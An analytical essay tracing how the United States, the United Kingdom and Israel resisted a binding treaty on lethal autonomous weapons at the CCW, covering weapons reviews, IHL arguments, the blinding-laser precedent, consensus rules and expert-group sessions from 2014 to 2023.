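# US, UK and Israeli opposition to an autonomous weapons treaty at the CCW since 2014

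## The convention, the law of war and weapons reviews

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need their own treaty. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Most governments that have taken a side want new binding rules. For most of that time the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel resisted them, as Russia often did. They argued that international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing how wars are fought, already covers autonomous weapons, that each state can check its own weapons against that law, and that any further agreement should be non-binding.

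US, UK and Israeli opposition to a treaty rested partly on their interpretation of the law and partly on the CCW's consensus rule, which lets a single government block an agreement.

### A framework with protocols

In the early 1970s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, was preparing additions to the Geneva Conventions. Mathews recounts that government experts proposed including limits on napalm, fragmentation weapons and anti-personnel landmines. States could not agree on which weapons to limit, so Additional Protocol I, the treaty they finished in 1977, sets general rules for attacks and leaves out limits on most specific weapons. The CCW grew out of that failure to agree. A separate United Nations conference adopted it in October 1980, with three protocols covering fragments that X-rays cannot detect, landmines and booby-traps,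 and incendiary weapons.

The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) bans weapons only through its protocols, and each state chooses which protocols to accept. Article 4 requires a state to accept at least two when it joins. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and then individually for each state that consents later. Two more protocols followed, one in 1995 and one in 2003. According to the ICRC (2023), the convention's rules at first applied only to wars between states but now apply in all armed conflicts.

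The United Nations' treaty record lists 128 parties to the convention, known in the treaty as High Contracting Parties. Russia has been one since 1982. The United Kingdom, Israel and the United States joined within six weeks of one another in early 1995. The United Kingdom accepted all three original protocols, the United States accepted the one on incendiary weapons only in January 2009, and Israel has never accepted that one. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the governments that accepted it. It could still affect an opponent indirectly, because other governments, perhaps including the opponent's own allies, could use a text with the CCW's authority as a standard for judging its weapons whether or not it signed.

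### The blinding lasers precedent

Treaty supporters most often want to repeat the fourth protocol, because it banned a weapon before armies had fielded it. In September 1995, *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that the ICRC and campaign groups counted Britain, Israel, Russia and the United States among the countries researching blinding lasers. No one was yet mass-producing them.

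The procedure took about two years. In December 1993 the convention's parties asked the UN Secretary-General to call a conference to review the treaty, and a group of governmental experts met four times to prepare it. The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995 with 44 parties present, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Russia. One of its committees worked on a draft protocol over five meetings. The United Nations' *Final Document* (1996) records that the conference adopted the text by consensus on 13 October. The protocol prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind the unaided eye permanently and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. When it took effect in July 1998, an ICRC press release, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), called it the first agreement since 1868 to ban a weapon before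 it was deployed on the battlefield.

On 1 September 1995, according to Human Rights Watch, the US defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers designed to blind permanently and supported negotiations on a ban. The most important potential objector had therefore changed its policy before the conference opened less than four weeks later. The ban was also narrow. It does not cover lasers that blind as a side effect, such as rangefinders, whose users need only take feasible precautions.

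How far this applies to autonomous weapons is debatable. The Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that Russia has maintained there is no proper legal precedent for banning an entire class of weapons in advance. Protocol IV is a precedent for banning weapons in advance, but not for banning an entire class, because it covers only a small share of military lasers. A blinding laser also has an identifiable purpose and one recognisable effect on the human body, whereas autonomy is a way of operating many kinds of weapon, from missiles to drones, so a drafter has to specify which uses of it are objectionable.

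### The consensus rule and Article 8

The Vienna conference also tried to tighten the rules on landmines but ran out of time, and it needed two further sessions to adopt an amended protocol, again by consensus, in May 1996. The amended protocol did not ban landmines. States that wanted a ban negotiated one outside the CCW, in the Ottawa process of 1997, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. IFSH's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from a peace research institute in Hamburg, attributes both moves to the CCW's practice of deciding only when no party objects.

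The parties need consensus not only to adopt treaties but also to set an expert group's mandate, adopt its report and even start a meeting. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella 2024) describes how, in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties held their annual meeting informally. At the 2021 review conference, Ireland complained that consensus had handed a veto "to a small number of states" (Human Rights Watch 2021). Defenders of the veto argue that a rule is more likely to affect the weapons that matter if the main military powers have accepted it, and the IFSH brief concedes that compliance is more likely when everyone has agreed.

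No clause of the convention requires consensus. The 1980 conference adopted it without a vote because, according to IFSH, delegates could not agree on how to vote. Article 8 provides that later protocols be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", and the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refer decisions back to Article 8 without mentioning consensus. In 1995 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised that the failure to choose a voting method in 1980 created no rule for the future, and that a conference could choose another method.

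IFSH, citing Rule 18, concludes that a majority could introduce two-thirds voting as a procedural matter. This seems too quick, because Rule 18 sets a quorum, the number of participating states needed for a valid decision, but no threshold for winning a vote. A conference that wanted to abandon consensus would first have to settle how to make that decision. The expert group on LAWS has even less room to abandon consensus, since its recent mandates, as quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, instruct it to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus".

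Treaty supporters have looked to Article 8 of the convention for a way around the opposition. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, describes the procedure. A state or group of states sends the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol. The Secretary-General asks every party for its view, and if 65 or more agree, a negotiating conference follows.

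The treaty text supports this, though it leaves some doubt about how to count the majority. Article 8(2) requires a majority of at least eighteen parties, a minimum that mattered when the convention had only twenty. The majority could be of all parties or only of those that reply. The campaigners' figure of 65 uses the stricter reading, half of the 128 parties plus one. Once a majority agrees, the Secretary-General must promptly convene a conference and invite all states, including those outside the CCW, and no single party can prevent it.

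A majority could convene a conference, but the conference would still have to adopt any protocol in the same way the convention was adopted in 1980. If that means consensus, any state could still block the protocol at the end. If the 1995 legal opinion is right, the conference could vote, and the result would bind only the states that then accepted it. Opponents could stay out, much as they stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition treaties. The parties did not take this route at their November 2026 review conference, which kept to consensus. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (AFP in The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that the conference replaced the word "negotiate" with "elaborate" to satisfy objectors.

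### What the law of war asks of an attacker

The three governments base their legal case on rules much older than the debate about autonomy. Additional Protocol I sets out these rules in detail. States outside the Protocol do not always accept its exact wording, but they accept the core of the rules as customary law, which binds every state because states follow it out of a sense of obligation.

Under the rule of *distinction*, an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage at the time. The attacker has to judge whether a particular person or building is a lawful target at that moment. A radar signal is sometimes nearly enough to decide this, but the answer often depends on context. A soldier who is surrendering, or too badly wounded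 to fight, is no longer a lawful target, and a school can become one while troops are firing from its windows.

The *ban on indiscriminate weapons* concerns the weapon itself more than any particular attack. It prohibits using a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. Applying the ban means judging how reliably the weapon hits what its user intends, and in what surroundings. Tests can show much of this before any battle.

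*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. An attacker must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must therefore forecast both the harm and the advantage, then compare them without a common unit. The law assesses a commander's decision on the information the commander had when making it. Israel stated this in a formal understanding when it joined the CCW. With an autonomous weapon, that information may date from activation, while the strike comes later and against a target the commander has never seen.

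*Precautions in attack* require the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the civilian harm would be excessive. The attacker must keep judging what is feasible until impact. An unsupervised weapon is poorly suited to the duty to call off an attack, unless its sensors can detect a change in circumstances or the commander has confined it to an area and a period in which change is unlikely.

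These duties fall on people, which matters for the later debate. A machine cannot violate IHL, and no state at the CCW has needed to claim otherwise. The difficult question is whether a commander who sets the limits in advance has made all the judgments that the law requires.

### How a state reviews a weapon

Additional Protocol I also contains the check that the three governments relied on. Article 36 requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds the state.

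The duty to review can therefore arise as early as the research stage. Buying a finished weapon from abroad or adopting a new way of using an old one can also trigger it. A substantial modification may too, which is awkward for weapons whose software keeps changing after delivery.

The reviewers, usually a small team made up largely of lawyers, first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, as Protocol IV bans blinding lasers. If none does, they apply the general rules, asking whether the weapon would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, whether it is indiscriminate, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, since almost anything can be misused, and they need technical evidence about how it behaves. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, noted in a 2016 briefing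 to CCW delegates that some states also consider human rights law or the likely direction of future law.

Reviewers can approve a weapon, reject it, require design changes, or approve it on conditions, such as that forces keep it away from towns. They cannot clear a particular attack in advance, because proportionality and precautions depend on facts that exist only on the day. The commander deals with those facts when using an ordinary weapon, but autonomy moves some of that work to the review. If software will select the target, the reviewer has to assess how well it does so and the limits within which a commander may release the weapon.

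States do not have to publish their weapons reviews or even disclose that one took place, so few outsiders see the results, and no international body checks compliance. The group Article 36, which was campaigning for a treaty, knew of fewer than thirty states with a review process and reported a lack of evidence that reviews had stopped problematic weapons. The absence of known rejections proves little because the process is so secret, but this secrecy does mean that other governments have to take a reviewing state's assurances largely on trust.

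Of the three governments, only the United Kingdom is bound by Article 36, having ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998. The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Both still review weapons as a matter of national policy and practice, and the Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before Article 36 existed. Any state that may not use indiscriminate weapons has to find out whether its weapons are indiscriminate. Some participants in the CCW talks described the review itself as arguably a customary duty of all states, in which case the missing ratifications change little. If there is no such duty, the United States and Israel were offering as a safeguard a practice that they could narrow or drop on their own authority.

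### New rules or old ones

Whether such reviews are enough for autonomous weapons became one of the main disputes in Geneva, part of a wider debate over what further measures, if any, were needed. According to Digital Watch, the expert group had four options by 2018: a binding instrument, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing obligations apply, or no further legal measures, on the view that IHL already applies fully.

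Nobody disputed that last premise, but states disagreed over what follows from it. The lasers case shows why the premise does not settle the matter. In May 1995 the ICRC declared that existing law already prohibited blinding as a method of warfare, which Carnahan, in *Unnecessary Suffering, The Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, calls a striking departure from its earlier policy. The ICRC still wanted a protocol, and within months states had replaced an arguable inference from a general rule with a specific prohibition. But the states in Vienna could by then agree on which lasers were unacceptable. In the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, all states accepted that an attack requires human judgment somewhere, but they did not agree on how much, by whom or at what point before the strike. Supporters of a treaty wanted a common rule to settle these questions, while the United States, the United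 Kingdom and Israel held that each state could answer them from the law it already had.

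## The informal meetings and the first expert group, 2014–2019

The CCW parties held three informal meetings on LAWS, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, before they set up a formal expert group. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel used these meetings to explain why they would not negotiate a treaty. Their reasons differed, and by 2018 the differences had begun to affect how they dealt with other proposals.

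### The American case

In *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, the US delegate, Meier (2014), said that discussion was just beginning and that it was premature to decide where it should lead. But in the same speech, Meier suggested that talks on how states review new weapons could produce a set of best practices, which the parties might adopt by consensus at their 2016 review conference. In April 2016, Meier (2016) repeated the proposal in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* and said that the text would not be legally binding. So Washington wanted to postpone any decision about autonomous weapons themselves, but at first it was willing to adopt a non-binding document on how governments review their own weapons.

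The delegation also narrowed the subject in 2016, when Meier said the talks concerned only future weapons. That excluded homing torpedoes and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which shoot down aircraft and missiles. The United States did not think the talks needed a definition of LAWS yet.

The United States already had a policy for its own forces, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2012. Meier (2015) said in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* that the directive neither encourages nor prohibits LAWS. It requires senior officials' approval for any proposal to develop them, sets technical criteria and assigns responsibility for oversight, in addition to the normal rules for acquiring weapons. These extra steps should make failures that cause unintended attacks rarer and less harmful, and ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

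The delegation preferred that phrase to "meaningful human control", which it thought too subjective to be helpful. Meier argued that the relationship between people and machine extends throughout a weapon's development and use, not just the decision to engage a target. On this view, an engineer exercises judgment when deciding what a sensor will recognise, as does a commander when deciding where to release the weapon, even if nobody is watching when it strikes. The United States added that no single standard would fit every case. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, found it unclear how much judgment Washington thought an individual attack required. The complaint seems fair, since "appropriate" is at least as open to interpretation as "meaningful". The difference is that the Pentagon interprets its own directive, whereas other governments could hold the United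 States to a treaty standard.

By April 2018 the delegation was no longer just asking for time. Its working paper, the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), argued that autonomy could reduce civilian harm in five ways:

- Munitions can destroy or disarm themselves, as some anti-aircraft rounds do so that missed shots do not explode on the ground.
- Artificial intelligence can search hours of surveillance video and make commanders more aware of civilians nearby.
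- Planning software can estimate the damage around a target in minutes, where the work once took hours or days.
- Weapons that find their own targets can be more accurate. The paper cited the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, which homes in with its own radar after launch, and the Small Diameter Bomb II, then under development, which searches for, classifies and prioritises targets and carries a small warhead. Another example was the CBU-105, whose submunitions seek out armoured vehicles instead of scattering unguided.
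- Defensive weapons such as C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, give soldiers time to consider their response.

The paper concluded that states should encourage such innovation and not "stigmatize or ban" it. But much of the list has little to do with the weapons that campaigners wanted to ban. A rule against attacks without meaningful human control would not affect video analysis, planning software or self-destructing shells. The paper also cited the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. That is good evidence for precision, but the crews had chosen the bridge themselves. The Small Diameter Bomb and the CBU-105 are more relevant because they do some of the target selection, but the paper gave no casualty figures for either. Nearly all the evidence came from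 the kinds of weapon that Meier had excluded from the discussion two years earlier. It is reasonable to extrapolate from existing weapons to future ones, but the comparison should include their risks as well as their benefits.

### The British and Israeli cases

The United Kingdom made the most emphatic promise. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence said it "currently" had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention, according to Article 36's *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'* (2015). In May 2016 Foreign Office minister Tobias Ellwood wrote that Britain had no intention of *ever* seeking weapons that could operate without any human control. The letter appears in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016).

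How much this promise ruled out depended on the definition. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) recounts that the ministry had defined autonomous weapons partly as systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". A missile that matches sensor data against a stored list of targets does not meet that definition, so Britain could build one without breaking its promise. In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, Article 36 objected that the definition covered only machines that might never exist and placed no limits on systems in which computers repeatedly make targeting choices. A 2018 ministry paper was more flexible about the definition, and the group attributed the change to pressure from campaigners and a House of Lords committee.

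Ellwood gave three reasons for opposing a treaty. He said existing law was sufficient for assessing weapons and regulating their use, and that a new treaty might undermine it by implying otherwise. He also argued that more autonomy could bring benefits, including greater precision and fewer civilian casualties, and that it was too soon to ban "something we simply cannot define". The last reason is hard to reconcile with the promise, because the government had defined autonomous weapons well enough to renounce them. Agreeing on treaty wording that many governments read in the same way is harder than making a national pledge, but that difficulty is a reason to negotiate a definition.

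Britain said more about human control, and in 2018 it presented a working paper at the CCW on control across a weapon's development and use. In *From "pink eyed terminators" to a clear-eyed response*, written for the group Article 36, Moyes (2020) found a detailed position in the British statements. According to this position, people can keep control of a weapon by limiting the kinds of target it may attack, the area and period in which it operates, and the number of times it may use force. They also need to understand how it works, which depends on both design and training. Moyes thought other states could build on this position, but that the British government obscured it by insisting that existing law was sufficient.

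Israel concentrated on its weapons review procedure, which Yaron described to the third informal meeting in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2016). A military lawyer reviews each weapon before the project is formally approved, and often advises earlier, while officials are still deciding whether to start it. As is usual in weapons reviews, the lawyer checks the weapon against customary law and the treaties that bind Israel. If the weapon is lawful only under certain conditions, those conditions must go into the military's operational directives. Israel considered such reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons.

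Yaron also argued that human judgment would enter at every stage, from research and programming to the decision to use the weapon, because LAWS "will operate as designed and programmed by humans". A developer has to establish by testing that they will. Yaron accepted that testing sophisticated systems could take more resources, but presumed that any state able to develop LAWS would also have the resources to test them. On a ban, Israel told the November 2017 session that a careful and incremental approach was needed because of the weapons' "futuristic nature" and disagreement about what they were. The quotation comes from *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018), by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

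### The shared argument and the objections of 2016

Put together, the three governments' case runs roughly as follows:

1. IHL binds the people who use a weapon, however the weapon works.
2. A state that reviews its weapons will reject any that cannot comply with IHL, and restrict those that can comply only in some circumstances.
3. A treaty would therefore ban either weapons that the law already rules out, and add nothing, or weapons that forces could use lawfully, and deprive them of useful systems.

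The conclusion is that states should not negotiate a treaty. No government disputed the first premise. The third premise assumes that existing law already gives one answer for each weapon. If competent lawyers can disagree about how much human judgment an attack requires, a treaty could choose between their answers, a possibility the argument omits.

Critics mainly attacked the second premise. In its April 2016 briefing, Article 36 pointed out that few states were known to review weapons and that those states disclosed little. Its more fundamental complaint was that review bodies differ in membership and in the law they consider, and that no agreed rule told them how much human control was enough. Israel's lawyers, for example, consider the treaties Israel has joined, so lawyers elsewhere, applying other treaties, could properly reach the opposite result on the same weapon. Article 36 also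 feared that each approval would make the next one easier, until small teams of lawyers had used precedent to settle a question that no government had openly decided.

The three governments could partly answer the criticisms that few states review new weapons and that the reviews are secret. The low number matters less if the states that don't conduct reviews never acquire autonomous weapons, and Britain, Israel, Russia and the United States had all outlined their procedures at the CCW. But nobody knew whether every likely developer or buyer conducted reviews. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) set out the British process, and the government had hosted a conference on review methods in September 2015. Outsiders could now learn how Britain reviews a weapon, but not what it had decided about any particular one. The ICRC had asked states to share their experience of reviewing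 existing weapons with autonomous functions, which would have been more informative, but states mostly described their procedures.

The United States offered its best-practice document as an answer to differing standards, and Israel also favoured recommendations, provided they were flexible enough for different national systems. These could have helped governments that had no review process. Boulanin argued in *Implementing Article 36 weapon reviews in the light of increasing autonomy* that the case for cooperation was strong because the necessary assessments take significant money and expertise. But even with flexible advice, two well-run reviews could still have reached different conclusions about human control. Davis and Verbruggen report in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that by November 2017 most states agreed that reviews were an excellent tool, but there was no consensus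 that they were enough on their own.

### A munition that homes on radar

Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles an area until it detects an enemy air-defence radar and then dives onto it without anyone confirming the target first.

A review before deployment can settle many questions about the munition. No treaty specifically bans it, and its warhead injures people much as other explosives do. Engineers can test how reliably the sensor tells a military radar from one at a civilian airport or on a fishing boat, how close to the radar the munition lands, and what happens if the radar switches off or the fuel runs out. If the results are poor, the reviewers can require a shorter list of signals or a self-destruct mechanism, and can forbid using the munition near civilian airfields.

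A review of the munition and its software cannot establish what will be near the radar when the munition strikes. A radar mounted on a truck gives off the same signal in an empty valley as it does beside a block of flats, where the attack might kill so many people that it would be unlawful. The munition cannot weigh those deaths against the military advantage, so the commander has to do it at launch, for every place where the truck might turn up. That is feasible for a twenty-minute flight over desert that the army has just surveyed. It is closer to guesswork for a six-hour flight over a town, because the truck may move and people come home from work. The same review covers both flights because the munition and its software are the same.

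Opponents of a treaty could say that the law leaves decisions about the area and duration of an attack to commanders because a fixed time limit would be crude. Six hours over open sea may endanger fewer civilians than five minutes over a market. But a treaty could require commanders to limit area and duration without setting the same time limit for every attack. Britain already described control in similar terms. Moyes argued that other states might not agree that existing law required such limits, and a British review could not make them agree.

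The definitions also left out weapons like the one in this example. The munition does not understand anyone's intent, so it falls outside the British definition, and the United States had said in 2016 that existing homing munitions were not LAWS. Yet such weapons already raise the question of human control.

### The expert group and the Franco-German proposal

In December 2016 the CCW's fifth review conference replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties. The GGE was due to meet twice in 2017, but the first session was cancelled because states, mainly Brazil, had not paid their contributions. The group met for five days that November under an Indian chair, Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. By the end of the session 22 states supported a ban, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 developing countries, wanted negotiations on new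 law.

France and Germany proposed a compromise in the form of a political declaration that would not be legally binding, followed by a code of conduct. The EU, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported it. According to Wareham, the United States replied that it did not support developing either a politically or a legally binding agreement at that time.

This refusal was firmer than earlier US statements had suggested, since Washington had twice proposed a non-binding document of its own. The most likely explanation is that the documents differed in content. A guide to weapons reviews would have described what the Pentagon already did. The declaration, as the Group of Governmental Experts (2018) later summarised it, would have affirmed that human control is necessary in the use of force, and the United States had spent years arguing against human control as the standard.

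Wareham counts Britain, Israel, Russia and the United States among the strong opponents of even a political commitment in 2017. Britain had moved from this position by the August 2018 session, when Acheson (2018), in *New law needed now*, reported that it was "open to further discussing a possible political declaration". Israel preferred to continue the discussions. The United States and Russia rejected a treaty, a declaration and a code of conduct.

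### The dispute of August 2018

Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate that August to negotiate a legally binding instrument on meaningful human control. Most states wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2019, but after a session that ran past 1 a.m. on Saturday, the GGE recommended only that it continue under its existing mandate to explore options.

The official report lists the options without naming the states that opposed them. Acheson's *Mind the downward spiral* (2018) named five states that had blocked anything more than a discussion mandate: Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Acheson was campaigning for a treaty, but a news report in the *Independent*, Busby and Cuthbertson's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting* (2018), named the same five. Australia's place on the list is the least certain, because days earlier Acheson had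 counted it among the states that seemed to favour a political declaration. In November, however, it did support extending the existing mandate, as Australia's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018) confirms. Britain is on neither list. It also opposed a treaty but, unlike the United States, was open to a declaration.

Russia and the United States both opposed a ban, for partly different reasons. Both said that states should apply and comply with existing law, but Russia also objected that such a ban had no precedent. Agreeing on a definition of LAWS would resolve Britain's objection that nobody could define them, but it would not resolve Russia's. Russia nevertheless worked on a definition. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an April 2018 Russian paper on how to arrive at one, whereas the United States had said two years earlier that the talks could proceed without it.

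Acheson also recorded American and Russian arguments that human rights law does not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons, and called this a backward step. The U.S. Delegation's *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015) had said that human rights law would be vital in discussing their use for policing and border control. The two American positions are compatible if the later one concerned only armed conflict, where the relationship between human rights law and IHL was already disputed.

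### The guiding principles

The same late-night session produced ten "possible guiding principles", which many delegates had not expected to negotiate. They affirm that IHL applies fully to LAWS, that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and that states must determine, in accordance with their existing obligations, whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The reference to existing obligations left open whether states outside Additional Protocol I had any duty to conduct reviews.

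The final text contains a weaker form of the American argument about benefits. Brazil, Mexico and several other Latin American governments refused to accept any reference to "benefits" of autonomous weapons, so the text recommends considering how the technologies might help uphold compliance with IHL. Another principle calls the CCW an appropriate framework because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. Israel had praised the CCW in much the same terms in December 2016.

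In 2019 the CCW parties endorsed eleven principles, adding one on human-machine interaction to the ten that the GGE had affirmed in 2018. Moyes thought the new principle was the most useful starting point for further work. But the original ten contain neither a standard of meaningful human control nor a commitment to negotiate, and the GGE affirmed them without prejudice to future discussions. In *Statement on Guiding Principles, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delivered for Human Rights Watch that March, Docherty (2019) called the principles an inadequate response to the danger. Docherty also objected that delegates were spending the afternoon on the principles instead of on the competing proposals for what to do next.

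## Non-binding alternatives, 2020–2023

The CCW parties endorsed the guiding principles in 2019 without deciding how to develop them. Treaty supporters regarded them as a starting point for negotiating rules. The United States thought that governments could already apply them and that the expert group should add non-binding detail, some of which the American delegation drafted in 2020.

### The American reading of the principles

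*U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) goes through the principles in order and proposes conclusions for the group to adopt. Its comments on IHL, responsibility and weapons reviews show that the U.S. delegation thought existing law already settled many questions in these areas.

On the first principle, the application of IHL, the delegation distinguished three uses of autonomy: guiding a weapon to a target the operator has chosen, informing the operator's choice, and selecting targets the operator did not know about when activating the weapon. Campaigners objected mainly to the third use, which the United States wanted the group to declare lawful under certain conditions. A commander could comply with the rule of distinction by using the weapon in an area that is itself a military objective, or by intending to hit a class of military targets with a weapon reliable enough to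 find them. The commander would also have to weigh the expected civilian harm over the whole area and period of operation, and take feasible precautions.

The United States argued that a commander could make the necessary judgments in advance, given enough information and a reliable weapon. Its example was an active protection system, which intercepts projectiles fired at the unit it defends. This is about the easiest case, since an incoming shell is a military target wherever it appears. The delegation did not say how reliable a weapon must be when its targets are harder to recognise, and it said only that precautions "may" include monitoring the weapon.

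The delegation proposed that a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do with these weapons, and that designers, officials, commanders and operators remain responsible for their own decisions. It also proposed that unintended harm from accidents or malfunctions "is not a violation of IHL as such". This is a defensible account of the law on ordinary weapons. If it is applied to a weapon that selects its own targets, a software fault could kill civilians without anyone having broken the law, provided that people had tested and used the weapon with proper care.

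The United States said it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law" and called weapons reviews a good practice, so by its own account the main safeguard in its case against a treaty was voluntary. It still recommended fairly demanding practices, under which lawyers would advise throughout development and base their expectations on realistic tests.

Later that month, in the U.S. government's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the delegation said it was not persuaded that a treaty was necessary and warned against codifying conclusions that new technology might make obsolete. It also said that "form must follow function", meaning that the group should agree on substance before choosing a legal form. That order is sensible, but the delegation already considered existing law sufficient, so it had largely decided on the form.

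### The 2021 sessions and the review conference

The expert group met for twenty days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year, to prepare for the CCW's sixth review conference. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that most states that gave a view at the September session wanted new law, including at least twenty individual governments and the Non-Aligned Movement. It named India, Russia and the United States as the most notable opponents. In December, the Congressional Research Service listed eleven states that opposed a pre-emptive ban, including the United Kingdom, Israel, France and Germany, but cautioned that they did not necessarily agree on an alternative.

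The Belgian chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, suggested that the parties adopt a political declaration and then a mandate to work towards an "instrument" on regulating autonomous weapons. Bruun (2022), in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, reports that India, Turkey and the United States found the draft declaration too far-reaching. The American delegation also worried that "instrument" implied something binding.

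Britain and Israel argued that it would be enough to clarify existing law and set positive obligations on how states use the weapons. Britain was among the delegations that took up the idea of a compendium of existing rules. Israel was more concerned with limiting what the group said. It joined Canada and the United States in opposing the term "human control", which most delegations preferred, and joined India and Russia in insisting that the talks cover only *lethal* systems.

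AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported that on 2 December an American official, Josh Dorosin, rejected a binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. The United States had rejected the Franco-German code of conduct three years earlier, but the new proposal suited Washington better because it rested on compliance with existing law instead of human control. With most participants now asking for a treaty, the United States may also have thought it unwise to have nothing to offer.

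The proposal made little progress. The group agreed on only a few paragraphs, and the chair had to issue the substantive text as a personal summary. Bruun writes that many delegations mainly blamed Russia, because it opposed the chair's whole plan and wanted to renew the old mandate. After informal consultations, the review conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It allotted ten days of meetings for 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. Sixteen governments, including Austria, Germany and the Netherlands, complained that states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

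Under this mandate, states could propose anything from a manual to a draft protocol, but they could not start treaty negotiations. The United States got the outcome it wanted without having to block the conference alone. Russia refused so much that nobody found out how far the United States would have gone to reach agreement on a declaration.

### What the general rules leave open

The case for new law had become more specific that year. The ICRC had asked for agreed limits since 2015, and in May 2021 it recommended that states make them legally binding. The ICRC's concern was that the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. It proposed two prohibitions:

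- Weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.
- Weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

States would regulate all other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, where and how long they operate, and the situations in which forces may use them, and by requiring effective human supervision. In a speech that month, the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, said that the new rules should both clarify and supplement existing law, partly for ethical reasons. A government could clarify existing law in a manual, but the ban on targeting people would change that law, because combatants are currently lawful targets.

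Human Rights Watch argued that the general rules assume a human attacker. Recognising surrender can depend on gestures and local culture, and proportionality requires judging circumstances that programmers cannot fully foresee. It added that the Geneva Conventions and their protocols contain no rule on meaningful human control because their drafters would have assumed that only people could apply force. Bruun reports that France, Japan, Russia and the United States, by contrast, thought that IHL did not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks to machines could be lawful and even improve compliance.

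The argument about surrender is partly a prediction about technology, and better sensors and software could weaken it. The arguments about the missing rule and accountability do not depend on what machines can do. Human Rights Watch held that a machine cannot be morally responsible for what it does, and the three governments agreed. Accountability is difficult when the people responsible for a weapon acted reasonably and could not have foreseen the result. The US government's own comment on malfunctions implies that there may be no violation of IHL in such cases.

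The United States replied that states should explain how existing rules on state and individual responsibility apply, and reinforce them through training, investigations and military discipline. On ethics, the delegation again pointed to greater accuracy and the protection of soldiers. This addresses the consequences of using autonomous weapons, but not the objection that a machine should not select a person to kill, however accurate it is.

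In *Application of International Humanitarian Law (IHL)*, a 2023 statement to the expert group, the United Kingdom said there was "no gap" in how the law applies. It argued that IHL could regulate autonomy because it does not depend on any particular technology, whereas a ban based on present technology would soon become outdated. It also rejected the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, arguing that the ban concerns a particular effect and autonomy does not have one.

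This is a good argument against banning artificial intelligence in weapons. It is weaker against the ICRC's proposals to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot foresee and those that target people, because neither category is defined by a particular technology.

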